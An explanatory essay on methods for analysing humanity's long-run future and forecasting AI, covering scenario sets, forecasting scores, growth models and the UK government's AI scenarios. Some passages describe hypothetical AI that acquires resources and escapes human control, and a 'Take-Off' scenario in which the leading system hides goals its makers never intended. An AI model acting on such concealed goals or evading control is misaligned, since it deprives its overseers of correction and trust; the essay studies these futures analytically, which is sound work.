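# Methods for analysing humanity's long-run future and forecasting AI through scenarios

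## What these analyses are and what they are for

Futures studies is the systematic study of how societies and technologies may develop, over horizons that range from a few years to the whole remaining history of humanity. A growing part of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Some researchers describe possible futures, and others reason from premises to a conclusion about what will happen. Governments and companies use both kinds of work to make decisions that cannot wait until the outcome is known.

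Take one question: what happens if AI comes to do most cognitive work? The literature contains answers in four quite different forms.

One way to analyse humanity's long-run future is to sort possible futures into *broad classes*. The futures in each class share one large feature but can differ in everything else, including dates. For example, humanity could die out, stay near its present level of technology, or reach a condition as different from ours as ours is from that of the first farmers. AI that does most cognitive work would make the second of these hard to sustain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up the best-known list of such classes.

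A *scenario set* presents several contrasting answers, chosen to span the main uncertainties. Two of the five futures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assume that AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In "Augmented Growth", labour markets adapt, people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes people out of most tasks and most of the profits go abroad.

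A *detailed path* is a single scenario told step by step, with dates and quantities. In an invented example, an AI company hands most of its own research to its models in March 2029. By November its rivals have followed and law firms have stopped hiring graduates, and the next spring a frightened government takes control of the largest data centres. The most famous detailed path is *AI 2027*, by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues.

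The last form is the *argument from premises*. For example, companies will build AI that does most cognitive work, because doing so is profitable. Such a system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference from people. So unless its makers learn to give it goals that suit humanity, people will probably lose control of it. The second premise is called the orthogonality thesis, which *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes as the claim that arbitrarily high intelligence is compatible with a wide range of ultimate goals. The argument doesn't specify dates or particular companies. It covers every future in which its premises hold, and someone who rejects it has to reject a premise or the inference. By contrast, readers can check the invented path above against events in March 2029.

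### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one possible course of events or future state, with its causes. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a range, whose accuracy can be measured against what does happen. "There is a 30 per cent chance that AI does most cognitive work by 2035" is a forecast. "Suppose AI does most cognitive work by 2035. Lawyers' wages fall first, because clients can check a contract cheaply" is the start of a scenario, and its author makes no claim about how likely any of it is.

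Usage is often looser than this. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) deliberately extend the word "scenario" to predictive work because many practitioners already use it that way, though they concede that the pioneers Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have refused to do so. Kokotajlo calls *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast". He told the Lawfare podcast that it was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to its authors, and that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways. In an interview with Jasmine Sun, he distinguished it from fiction, which people mostly write to entertain or to prove a point. Since *AI 2027* uses the form of a scenario to make a forecast, it is fair to judge it as a forecast.

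Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, gave the classic argument for scenarios with no probability attached. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today. They are often right, which he thought makes them dangerous, because their forecasts fail at the large shifts, when a company needs them most. Strictly, he thought, one can forecast only what is already predetermined. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that. Where the future is open, he argued, a planner does better to study the uncertainties than to pick a number. Wack's evidence was a handful of spectacular misses, and the American economic forecasters he cites did quite well for more than half of the period in question. His evidence therefore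 supports distrusting forecasts near turning points, but not giving up forecasts altogether.

### Four purposes and four standards

Börjeson and colleagues sort scenario work by what its user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a given target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these questions to predictive, explorative and normative modes of thinking. Van Notten and colleagues (2003) also separate exploration from decision support, because a scholar who wants to understand what can happen needs something different from a minister who wants to know whether a policy would survive it. Together, these distinctions give four purposes: to predict, to explore, to test plans and to recommend. Each purpose has its own standard of success, and much bad criticism and bad defence of work on the future comes from applying the wrong standard.

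A prediction succeeds if it is accurate. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent, so the forecast failed, and any useful discussion it prompted would not change that.

That reply can be a good one for an exploration. Avin holds that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that the available tools can still widen the range of futures people consider, make surprises rarer and give people a common language for discussing which futures to seek or avoid. Wack wrote of Shell's early exploratory scenarios that their goal "is not action but understanding". A scenario that did not come true therefore does not refute an exploration, since at most one of five contrasting futures can come true as written. But an exploration can still fail. It may rely on causes that could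 not operate, its parts may contradict one another, or its scenarios may be so similar that none of them includes the development that mattered. It may also be trivial, like the scenarios Wack dismissed for merely putting the price of oil at $20 or at $40 a barrel.

Scenarios for testing plans have to show a decision-maker where a plan fails, which is harder than exploring possible futures. Wack saw this difference at Shell, where planners presented top management with four internally consistent scenarios that covered a wide range of futures. Management could not use them, because they gave some insight into the oil market but no basis for judging a strategy.

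An unlikely event can still be worth analysing if it is plausible and very important and nobody has prepared for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by its human authors, gives the example of defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one unlikely. The UK's Government Office for Science goes further and leaves all UK government interventions out of its five scenarios, so that officials can test policies against them. If someone later scored those scenarios as predictions, any change caused by a successful policy would count as an error.

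Analyses that make recommendations start from a future worth reaching or avoiding and ask what steps would bring it about or prevent it. Futures researchers call this *backcasting* when the reasoning runs backwards from the target. Critics can question whether the target is a good one and whether the steps would work, but it is no objection that nobody took the steps. Recommendation mixes badly with prediction, because an author may forecast a future in the hope of bringing it about. *AI 2027* denies any such intention in a footnote, which a commenter quotes in the online discussion *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, and expresses the hope that its story does not come true.

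In practice, these documents rarely keep to one purpose. The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios "are not predictions", which is true of the five narratives. But the key findings in the same document state that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that by 2030 AI systems will likely operate with more autonomy than now. These are predictions, if vague ones, and readers should treat them as such. Accounts of Shell's scenarios also differ on whether they were meant to predict. The introduction to Wack's 1985 article credits the company's planners with having prepared management for the oil crisis of 1973, though not for its timing, which encourages readers to judge scenarios by what they predicted correctly. A later article in the Harvard Business Review (2013) says that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

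Authors should settle what a scenario is for before anyone can check it against events. Otherwise, an author can present a scenario as a best guess and, when it turns out wrong, say it was only meant to provoke thought, a standard it can hardly fail.

### Four tools from probability

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. For two events A and B,

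P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent probability to AI doing most cognitive work by 2035, and 10 per cent to AI doing so and unemployment also exceeding one fifth of the workforce. The probability of such unemployment, given the AI, is then 0.10 / 0.40, or 25 per cent. Much of what scenario authors write is conditional in this way, such as the claim that many people will lose their jobs if AI capabilities increase rapidly. Readers who overlook the "if" will think the claim is much stronger than it is.

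Rearranging the formula gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B). Since no probability exceeds 1, two things together are never more probable than either one alone, which is known as the *conjunction rule*. Adding a detail to a story therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, even when the detail makes the story more convincing. For example, a path of ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

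In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For instance, they had to give the AIs a specific goal, and he recalls giving the one they chose a probability of maybe 10 or 20 per cent. The story as a whole cannot be more probable than that.

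Sarma and colleagues report a long-running disagreement about detailed paths. Defenders like them because they force critics to name the step they find implausible, and sceptics answer that a string of plausible steps can make an implausible whole. The sceptics are right about the probability, but the same is true of every complete description of the future, including those in which little happens, so their point cannot by itself favour one story over another. Readers need to know how much of the conclusion survives if a detail changes, for example whether people would still lose control if the AIs in the story had different goals. The conjunction rule also implies that a broad class is at least as probable as any single path inside it, which is the main reason for thinking in classes.

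*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Judging calibration therefore takes at least dozens of events. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

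The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and boldness together. Write each forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version counts both the event and its absence, which doubles the figures.)

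Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80, 70 and 10 per cent, and only the first happens. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.18, where lower is better. Someone who says 50 per cent for every event scores 0.25. A bolder forecaster who says 100, 100 and 0 per cent scores 0.33, which is worse than saying 50 per cent every time. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so overconfidence, like any other departure from what the forecaster believes, makes the expected score worse.

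Scoring a forecast requires a numerical probability and a question that events eventually settle. The Government Office for Science put the likelihood of its scenarios outside the scope of its work, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. Forecasts of AGI include numbers, but their outcomes are not known yet. Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has shown strong calibration on settled questions, but they warn that skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many readers would think these were the same event.

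### A short history

Herman Kahn began to write scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, which then worked mainly for the American military. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and, with Wiener, published *The Year 2000* in 1967, whose forecasts were specific enough for later researchers to check. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Case study how Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Ted Newland, Wack and others at Shell also started their first studies of alternative futures in 1967, with the Hudson Institute's help. Shell tried scenario planning in 1971, extended it in 1972 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973.

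Bostrom published "The Future of Humanity" in 2009 and *Superintelligence*, his book-length argument about advanced AI, in 2014. The current series of AI scenarios began in 2021, when Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits it with remarkable foresight. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* followed in 2024 and *AI 2027* in 2025. The Government Office for Science developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in April 2025 and published an updated set in June 2026.

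## Sorting the long-run future into broad classes

An analysis that extends thousands of years ahead can cover only a few large features of human life, such as whether anyone is alive and what their technology can do. It must leave out details such as who governs France or what a house costs.

The distant future isn't always harder to predict than the near future. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives the example of a traveller whose position is hard to predict one hour into her journey, but who will be at her destination after five hours. The example applies to history only if history has something like a destination. Bostrom's reason for thinking it does is what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided scientific and technological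 work never effectively stops. Wars and research budgets would then affect when people get a capability, but not whether they get it. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the conjecture, and a capability could be physically possible but remain unattainable however much work people do.

### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom plots technological development against time and marks a band on the graph as the human condition. Each of his classes is a shape the line can take.

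- Extinction: the line stops. Bostrom means humanity dying out with no successor, within about 100,000 years.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers over and over, and the line never leaves the band.
- Plateau: the line levels off inside the band, near today's level or somewhat above it.
- Posthumanity: the line leaves through the top of the band, either gradually or in a sudden jump.

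Bostrom counts a civilisation as posthuman if its population exceeds one trillion, its life expectancy exceeds 500 years, it has near-complete control over what most people see and hear most of the time, or it has undergone any other change of similar size. He admits that this definition is vague and arbitrary.

He derives the classes by working through the possible outcomes at each stage. If civilisation collapses worldwide, the survivors either eventually rebuild it or they don't, and he finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never recover from. If they rebuild, the new civilisation either lasts or collapses again. A series of collapses can end in extinction or in a civilisation that lasts. The only other possibility is a cycle that never ends. That would need a strange cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation whatever its institutions,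 yet never strong enough to kill everyone.

A plateau also needs an explanation, because physics doesn't seem to forbid a posthuman condition. Difficulty would only delay reaching one, provided people can split the work into steps and take them one at a time. Some technologies may be too complex to develop that way, but this would explain a plateau only if it were true of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. People could also decide to stop, but their decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance or mind control used to enforce it might itself amount to a posthuman condition.

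Bostrom concludes that the longer the horizon, the less likely humanity is to stay inside the band. His case is weakest against the possibility that humanity deliberately halts technological development. He concedes that a very stable political system with much greater surveillance powers than any current government could do this for a long time.

### Classes from research fields and from popular images

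*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) divides the future differently, into four classes. In the status quo class, civilisation stays broadly as it is. In the catastrophe class, one or more events seriously harm it. In the technological transformation class, radical breakthroughs put it on a different course, and in the astronomical expansion class, it spreads beyond Earth. Each class draws on its own body of research. For example, demographers and economists extrapolate trends, while astrobiologists study what spacefaring would allow. This makes it easy to bring evidence to each class, but the classification could easily miss a future that no discipline studies. Baum and colleagues consider such futures unlikely, without much argument, and accept that some scenarios fit several classes.

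Like Bostrom, Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last, but they are much less confident than he is that survivors of a collapse would recover. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans all had advanced agriculture and large trading networks without developing it. Survivors would find the cheapest coal and oil gone, though they could mine the ruins of cities for metal. Baum and colleagues expect agriculture to return if people lose it, but they tentatively treat recovery and permanent loss of industry as about equally likely.

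This disagreement matters for choosing which risks to reduce. Baum and colleagues use as an illustration the ethical view that all future welfare counts equally. On that view, extinction is far worse than any other disaster if survivors nearly always rebuild. If survivors often fail, preventing a very large catastrophe that spares some people could matter about as much as preventing extinction. A single industrial revolution can't settle whether survivors would rebuild, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, but it is enough to make Bostrom's confidence look premature.

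Jim Dator, a futures researcher at the University of Hawaii, started from what people already believe. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, describes how he collected images of the future from company plans, laws, politicians' statements, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. He found that he could sort nearly all of them into four piles:

- continued growth, the official view of almost every modern government;
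- collapse, whether to extinction or to a lower stage of development;
- discipline, in which people give up endless growth and organise life around survival, fair distribution or some deeper set of values;
- transformation, in which technology turns humanity into something else.

Dator uses the piles in workshops to break people's habit of assuming that the present will continue. In August 2006, more than 500 residents of Hawaii spent 45 minutes in each of two rooms, each furnished as a different version of the islands in 2050. The piles also serve as a template. In one post, the Institute for the Future applies them to the family, asking what it would be like under growth, collapse, discipline and transformation.

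Dator insists that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. He gives no argument for this, and the probabilities it implies depend on how he divides the futures. In an exercise for students of space exploration, he split continued growth into two futures, making five in all. If those five were equally probable, growth would have a 40 per cent chance instead of 25. Hines notes in *Fun with scenario archetypes* that three of the four main patterns keep at least the essence of the current system and only transformation replaces it. Someone who sorted futures by that feature alone would have two classes and, by Dator's reasoning, could give transformation a 50 per cent chance. Giving each future equal attention is sensible in a workshop, but it isn't evidence that they are equally probable.

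### How to test a classification

A good classification of futures covers every possibility and puts each in only one class. Knowing which class is correct should also change what someone does. Bostrom's four classes cover the possibilities fairly well, but they do worse at avoiding overlap and worst at guiding decisions.

Bostrom's classes cover almost every future, because a line on his graph has to stop, stay in the band or leave it, but they miss some futures near the bottom of the band. For example, a war might destroy industry and leave the survivors farming for the next 50,000 years without ever rebuilding it. They wouldn't be extinct or posthuman, they wouldn't collapse again, and both of the plateaus Bostrom draws lie at or above today's level. He would call this an existential disaster, his term for extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, but it fits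 none of his classes. It could be counted as a low plateau, but that would put endless subsistence farming in the same class as endless modern prosperity.

The classes overlap because a civilisation can belong to several in turn, for example by becoming posthuman and then dying out. Specifying a date removes most of the overlap, since a civilisation can't be both posthuman and extinct in the year 10,000. But a date doesn't help with a world government that halts technology by controlling what everyone sees and hears. Its society would count as a plateau because its technology has stopped advancing, and also as posthuman because its subjects' sensory experience is controlled.

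The classes are hard to use for making choices because posthumanity includes both a world where suffering is rare and a world where a few rulers control everyone else's experience. A government told that posthumanity is 80 per cent likely would not know whether to hurry towards it or try to prevent it. Splitting the class into good and bad futures would help, but the analyst would then have to defend a view of what is good. Bostrom avoids this by measuring technological development, which he declines to call progress.

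### How small risks add up

Bostrom's claim that the middle classes fade with time rests on simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened yet, and suppose it never changes. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A risk of 1 per cent a year compounds to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over a century. Smaller annual risks take longer to reach the same level.

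| Annual risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The formula also lets us compare estimates that cover different periods. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. These equal constant annual risks of about 0.07 per cent and at least 0.7 per cent, a tenfold difference. Both estimates could be too high because, as Bostrom points out, scholars who think the danger is severe may be more likely to write books about it.

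A civilisation on a plateau can leave it by dying out or by becoming posthuman. If the chance of the first is 5 per cent per century and the chance of the second is 15 per cent, the civilisation has an 80 per cent chance of staying on the plateau each century. The chance that it is still there after twenty centuries is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If it leaves, the chance that it does so by dying out is one in four. Doubling both probabilities would shorten the plateau but leave that proportion the same. A long horizon is therefore a good reason to doubt that the plateau will last, but it does not help predict whether extinction or posthumanity will follow. That depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which nobody knows how to measure.

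A plateau can last forever only if the chance of leaving it falls fast enough that the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite total. Suppose the chance is one half in the first century, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on. The chance of still being on the plateau after n centuries is then 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. If the chance of leaving instead halves every century, from a half to a quarter to an eighth and so on, the plateau has about a 29 per cent chance of lasting forever.

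The danger of extinction could fall for a civilisation that survives the next few centuries. Bostrom suggests that self-sustaining space colonies would make it harder for one disaster to kill everyone, that superintelligent planning could improve the chances of survival, and that any technology that was going to destroy humanity would have done so by then.

Analysts should also be careful about averaging annual risks. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival is almost nil in the first case and about 90 per cent in the second, so overall it is about 45 per cent. If the analyst first averages the two risks to 0.505 per cent a year, the chance of survival comes out below 1 per cent.

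### Growth curves

Bostrom's graphs and those of Baum and colleagues have no units on their vertical axes. Economists can plot a measurable quantity, usually gross world product, the value of everything the world's people produce in a year. This is broader than the measures some futurists choose. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated progress in computing, communications and biotechnology to a technological singularity around 2045, but Bostrom objects that a hand-picked set of fast-moving technologies exaggerates the overall pace of progress.

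Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits two million years of world product with a few periods of steady growth, which he calls modes. In the simplest version, total output Y at time t is a sum of exponentials,

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/τ₁) + c₂·2^(t/τ₂) + …,

where each τ is a doubling time and each c sets the size of a mode. The slowest mode dominates at first, and a faster one eventually overtakes it however small it was to begin with. Hanson's other version combines three modes, hunting, farming and industry, using what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution. For two modes A and B, this has the form

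Y = (A^ρ + B^ρ)^(1/ρ).

If ρ equals 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger ρ makes the change between modes sharper. Hanson finds a sharp change from hunting to farming and a smoother one from farming to industry.

In the three-mode version, the hunting economy doubled roughly every 220,000 years, the farming economy every 900 years and the industrial economy every six years. Each new mode therefore grew 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every nine to fifteen days. Each past mode also multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. An industrial economy takes 50 to 120 years to double eight times, depending on the estimate of its doubling time, so Hanson thinks a new mode could begin within a century. By the same pattern, the new mode would last about four months. Hanson later described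 one form it might take, an economy of copied human minds, in *The Age of Em*.

David Roodman, an economist, fits a single accelerating curve instead. The idea behind it, in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, is that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so can double faster. Leaving out its random shocks and a minor term, the model is

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B),

so the growth rate is s·Y^B, where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, the growth rate rises with output. Take B = 0.5, which is close to Roodman's fitted value, and suppose the next doubling takes 20 years. The one after that takes 14 years, then 10, then 7, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 68 years. Roodman (2026) puts the median year of this "explosion" at 2047.

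The most obvious objection to Hanson is that he has only two changes of mode to learn from. If the next mode were ten times faster than industry, the economy would double every seven months, and if it were a thousand times faster, every two days. His own estimate has changed a lot. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between one month and four years. *A note on historical economic growth* quotes his conditions, which are that one takes the model of successive modes seriously and that the next transition resembles the earlier ones. He says the pattern only "weakly suggests" his conclusion, which seems about right.

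The ancient data are also poor. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so researchers infer it from rough estimates of population and income. A commenter under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* says the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than ordinary argument. The commenter also warns that anyone can make any curve fit by treating every departure from it as error.

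Roodman builds randomness into growth, so that the model gives a probability distribution for each observation and can be contradicted by the data. He reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of those distributions, whereas only about one in five would if the model were well calibrated. History looks smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because the people who reconstructed the ancient figures smoothed them.

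Growth since the 1970s is a bigger problem for Roodman's model. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times for the world economy since the year 0, which shorten from 1,000 years to 15, for the doubling that ended in 1975, and then lengthen to 20 and more. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, accepts that his model doesn't reproduce the stable growth of recent decades well. Growth probably stopped accelerating because people no longer had more children as output rose. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can replace human labour. So the old acceleration could resume, but only if something takes the place of population growth. The curve alone gives no reason to expect this by 2047.

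A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* makes the related complaint that anyone who assumes growth rises with innovation, and innovation with population, has already assumed an explosion, and that the advanced mathematics adds little. That is largely true, but the assumption is reasonable. Roodman replies, in effect, that economists find accelerating growth easier to explain than constant growth. In his equation, growth is constant only if B is exactly zero.

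Roodman acknowledges that output can't become infinite. He finds that if the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, explosive growth can lead to implosion. This recalls World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long term and that the range of credible futures is wide.

Physical limits also count against steady growth. An economy that doubled every 20 years would double 500 times in 10,000 years, growing by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth could therefore continue at its current rate for the next few decades, but not over the long run.

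### A century of progress in a decade

Growth curves don't show what would cause the next acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies broad analysis to a much shorter horizon, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose that an intelligence explosion could cause it. The phrase comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

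MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research work AI systems can do is growing hundreds of times faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Total effort should therefore surge once AI's contribution rivals that of people. Their central estimate is roughly a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They list problems that would arrive close together in many versions of that decade, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy, a race for resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. They conclude that people should start preparing now, because some decisions will come too early to leave to later, wiser AI.

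An objection that Bostrom raises against any intelligence explosion also applies to this estimate. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, so progress speeds up only if ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ideas get harder to find, but expect effort to grow enough to outweigh this.

The parts of research that aren't thinking are harder to dismiss. Suppose a fifth of the time behind a typical discovery goes on building equipment, running trials and waiting for results. If AI eliminated the time spent on everything else, discoveries would come five times faster, and a century of progress would take twenty years. To fit it into ten, AI would also have to halve the time spent on that remaining fifth.

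## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

Broad classes are of little use to an official who has to decide this year whether to pay for retraining call-centre staff. She needs futures that differ in the things her decision depends on, such as how many firms use AI and whether it replaces their workers or assists them. Scenario planners usually produce such futures in seven steps:

1. List the drivers, which are the factors that could change the outcome.
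2. Pick the critical uncertainties, the drivers that matter most and whose future value nobody knows.
3. Define the values each uncertainty could take.
4. Combine those values in every possible way.
5. Remove the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. Choose a few of the rest.
7. Write each one up as a story.

The fourth step is mechanical, but the others depend on judgement, so two teams that follow the list faithfully can end up with quite different sets of scenarios.

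### The UK government's first set

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is a good example to follow because the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published its working for most of these steps. GO-Science built the scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that November, with help from more than 70 experts in universities, industry and government.

GO-Science first listed 27 factors, including how autonomous AI systems become, how scarce computing power is and how much conflict there is in the world. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

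GO-Science treated some other developments as close to certain and assumed them in every scenario. For example, it assumed that the most advanced models would keep improving for the next few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier. This resembles Wack's distinction between what is predetermined and what is still open. Fixing these developments keeps the list of uncertainties short, but if one of the assumptions fails, it can make all five scenarios less plausible.

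GO-Science then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In one outcome for capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to people's requests. In the other, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and acts without human input, even in the physical world. GO-Science concedes that allowing only two outcomes is unrealistic, but this limited the number of combinations to 32 (2⁵), and the team added the detail back when it wrote the stories.

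GO-Science looked for contradictions by comparing each extreme with the extremes of every other uncertainty. There are only 40 such pairs, and rejecting one removes every combination that contains it. For instance, if an analyst decides that AI of low capability could not be in use everywhere, that rules out eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations were left after GO-Science's comparisons.

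Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and interesting. All thirteen scenarios had already passed the test of coherence, and they could make 1,287 different sets of five, so the final set depended heavily on the vote. GO-Science also excluded any largely benign future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need new policies, which its scenarios leave out. The lack of a benign scenario therefore doesn't mean a good outcome is unlikely.

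Writing the stories tested the scenarios once more, because each story had to show how the world could get from 2023 to the scenario's end state by 2030. A combination can be coherent but impossible to reach in that time.

### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science kept the uncertainties almost unchanged when it updated the set in June 2026. After comments from peer reviewers, it made the effect on jobs a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from how many workers it replaces. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark the limits of what the office considers plausible by 2030. Even the lowest score for capability therefore means AI much more capable than the systems of 2026.

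Six scales of five points allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The office doesn't report working through them. Its method chapter describes how it filtered the combinations in 2023, but for 2026 it describes a revision, in which the office collected new evidence, redrew the axes and rewrote the stories. It then tested them in workshops and peer review. The five new scenarios are:

- Slow Burn: progress slows after 2028. Firms use AI widely but rarely let it act alone.
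- Open Frontier: progress also slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best commercial ones, and criminals use them as well as businesses.
- Augmented Growth: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but unemployment stays stable and allied countries agree on safety standards.
- Transformation Economy: AI has the same abilities, but unemployment reaches the level of a recession.
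- Take-Off: from 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the leading system has concealed goals that its makers never intended.

The table gives the scores for both sets. A high access score means many companies compete at the frontier and the public can use the best systems, and a high safety score means AI is safe.

| Year | Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Job losses | Cooperation |
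|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
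| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The best feature of the new set is that it has two pairs of scenarios with matching capability scores. Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy shows how much depends on things other than the technology. Take-Off is not in a pair because it is the only scenario with a capability score above 3. It also has the lowest possible scores for safety and cooperation.

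The first set of scenarios covered more combinations of capability, safety and use. Knife's Edge combined the highest capability with a safety score of 4, and Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the same capability with little use. The office merged the two into Take-Off because they overlapped, so the new set has neither very capable AI that is fairly safe nor very capable AI that few people use. The office acknowledges the second gap, saying that its scenarios generally assume people use AI more as it gets more capable, though laws, habits or restricted access could prevent this. A department that wants to plan for either case has to write its own scenario.

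The scores are rough, and the office chose them to suit the stories, so they shouldn't be treated as measurements. The office says it lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 partly to reflect the themes of the story more accurately. It also gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the narrative but a 2 in the annex that compares the two sets.

Neither set gives probabilities, and the office's general account of scenarios suggests why. It argues that under deep uncertainty people don't even know the range of possible outcomes, and calculating probabilities can't remove that ignorance. Probabilities would also be hard to interpret, because the office says the real future will combine elements of its scenarios and could move from one to another. If Open Frontier were given a 20 per cent chance, it would be unclear what would count as that scenario happening. The five probabilities also would not need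 to add up to 100 per cent. Whether authors should give probabilities anyway is disputed.

### How many uncertainties to use

Convergence Analysis, a research group that uses scenarios to study AI risk, reviews scenario sets with one to fourteen uncertainties. The economist Anton Korinek varied only one, the arrival of AGI, which comes in about five years, in about twenty, or not within the period. A common design combines two uncertainties, each with two extremes, into a grid of four scenarios.

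A grid of scenarios is easy to remember, but each cell describes only one future, so everything else about that future has to follow from its place in the grid. If the axes are the speed of progress and the number of developers, for example, the author has to decide whether AI is safe when progress is fast and developers are few, and the set will leave out the other outcome under those conditions.

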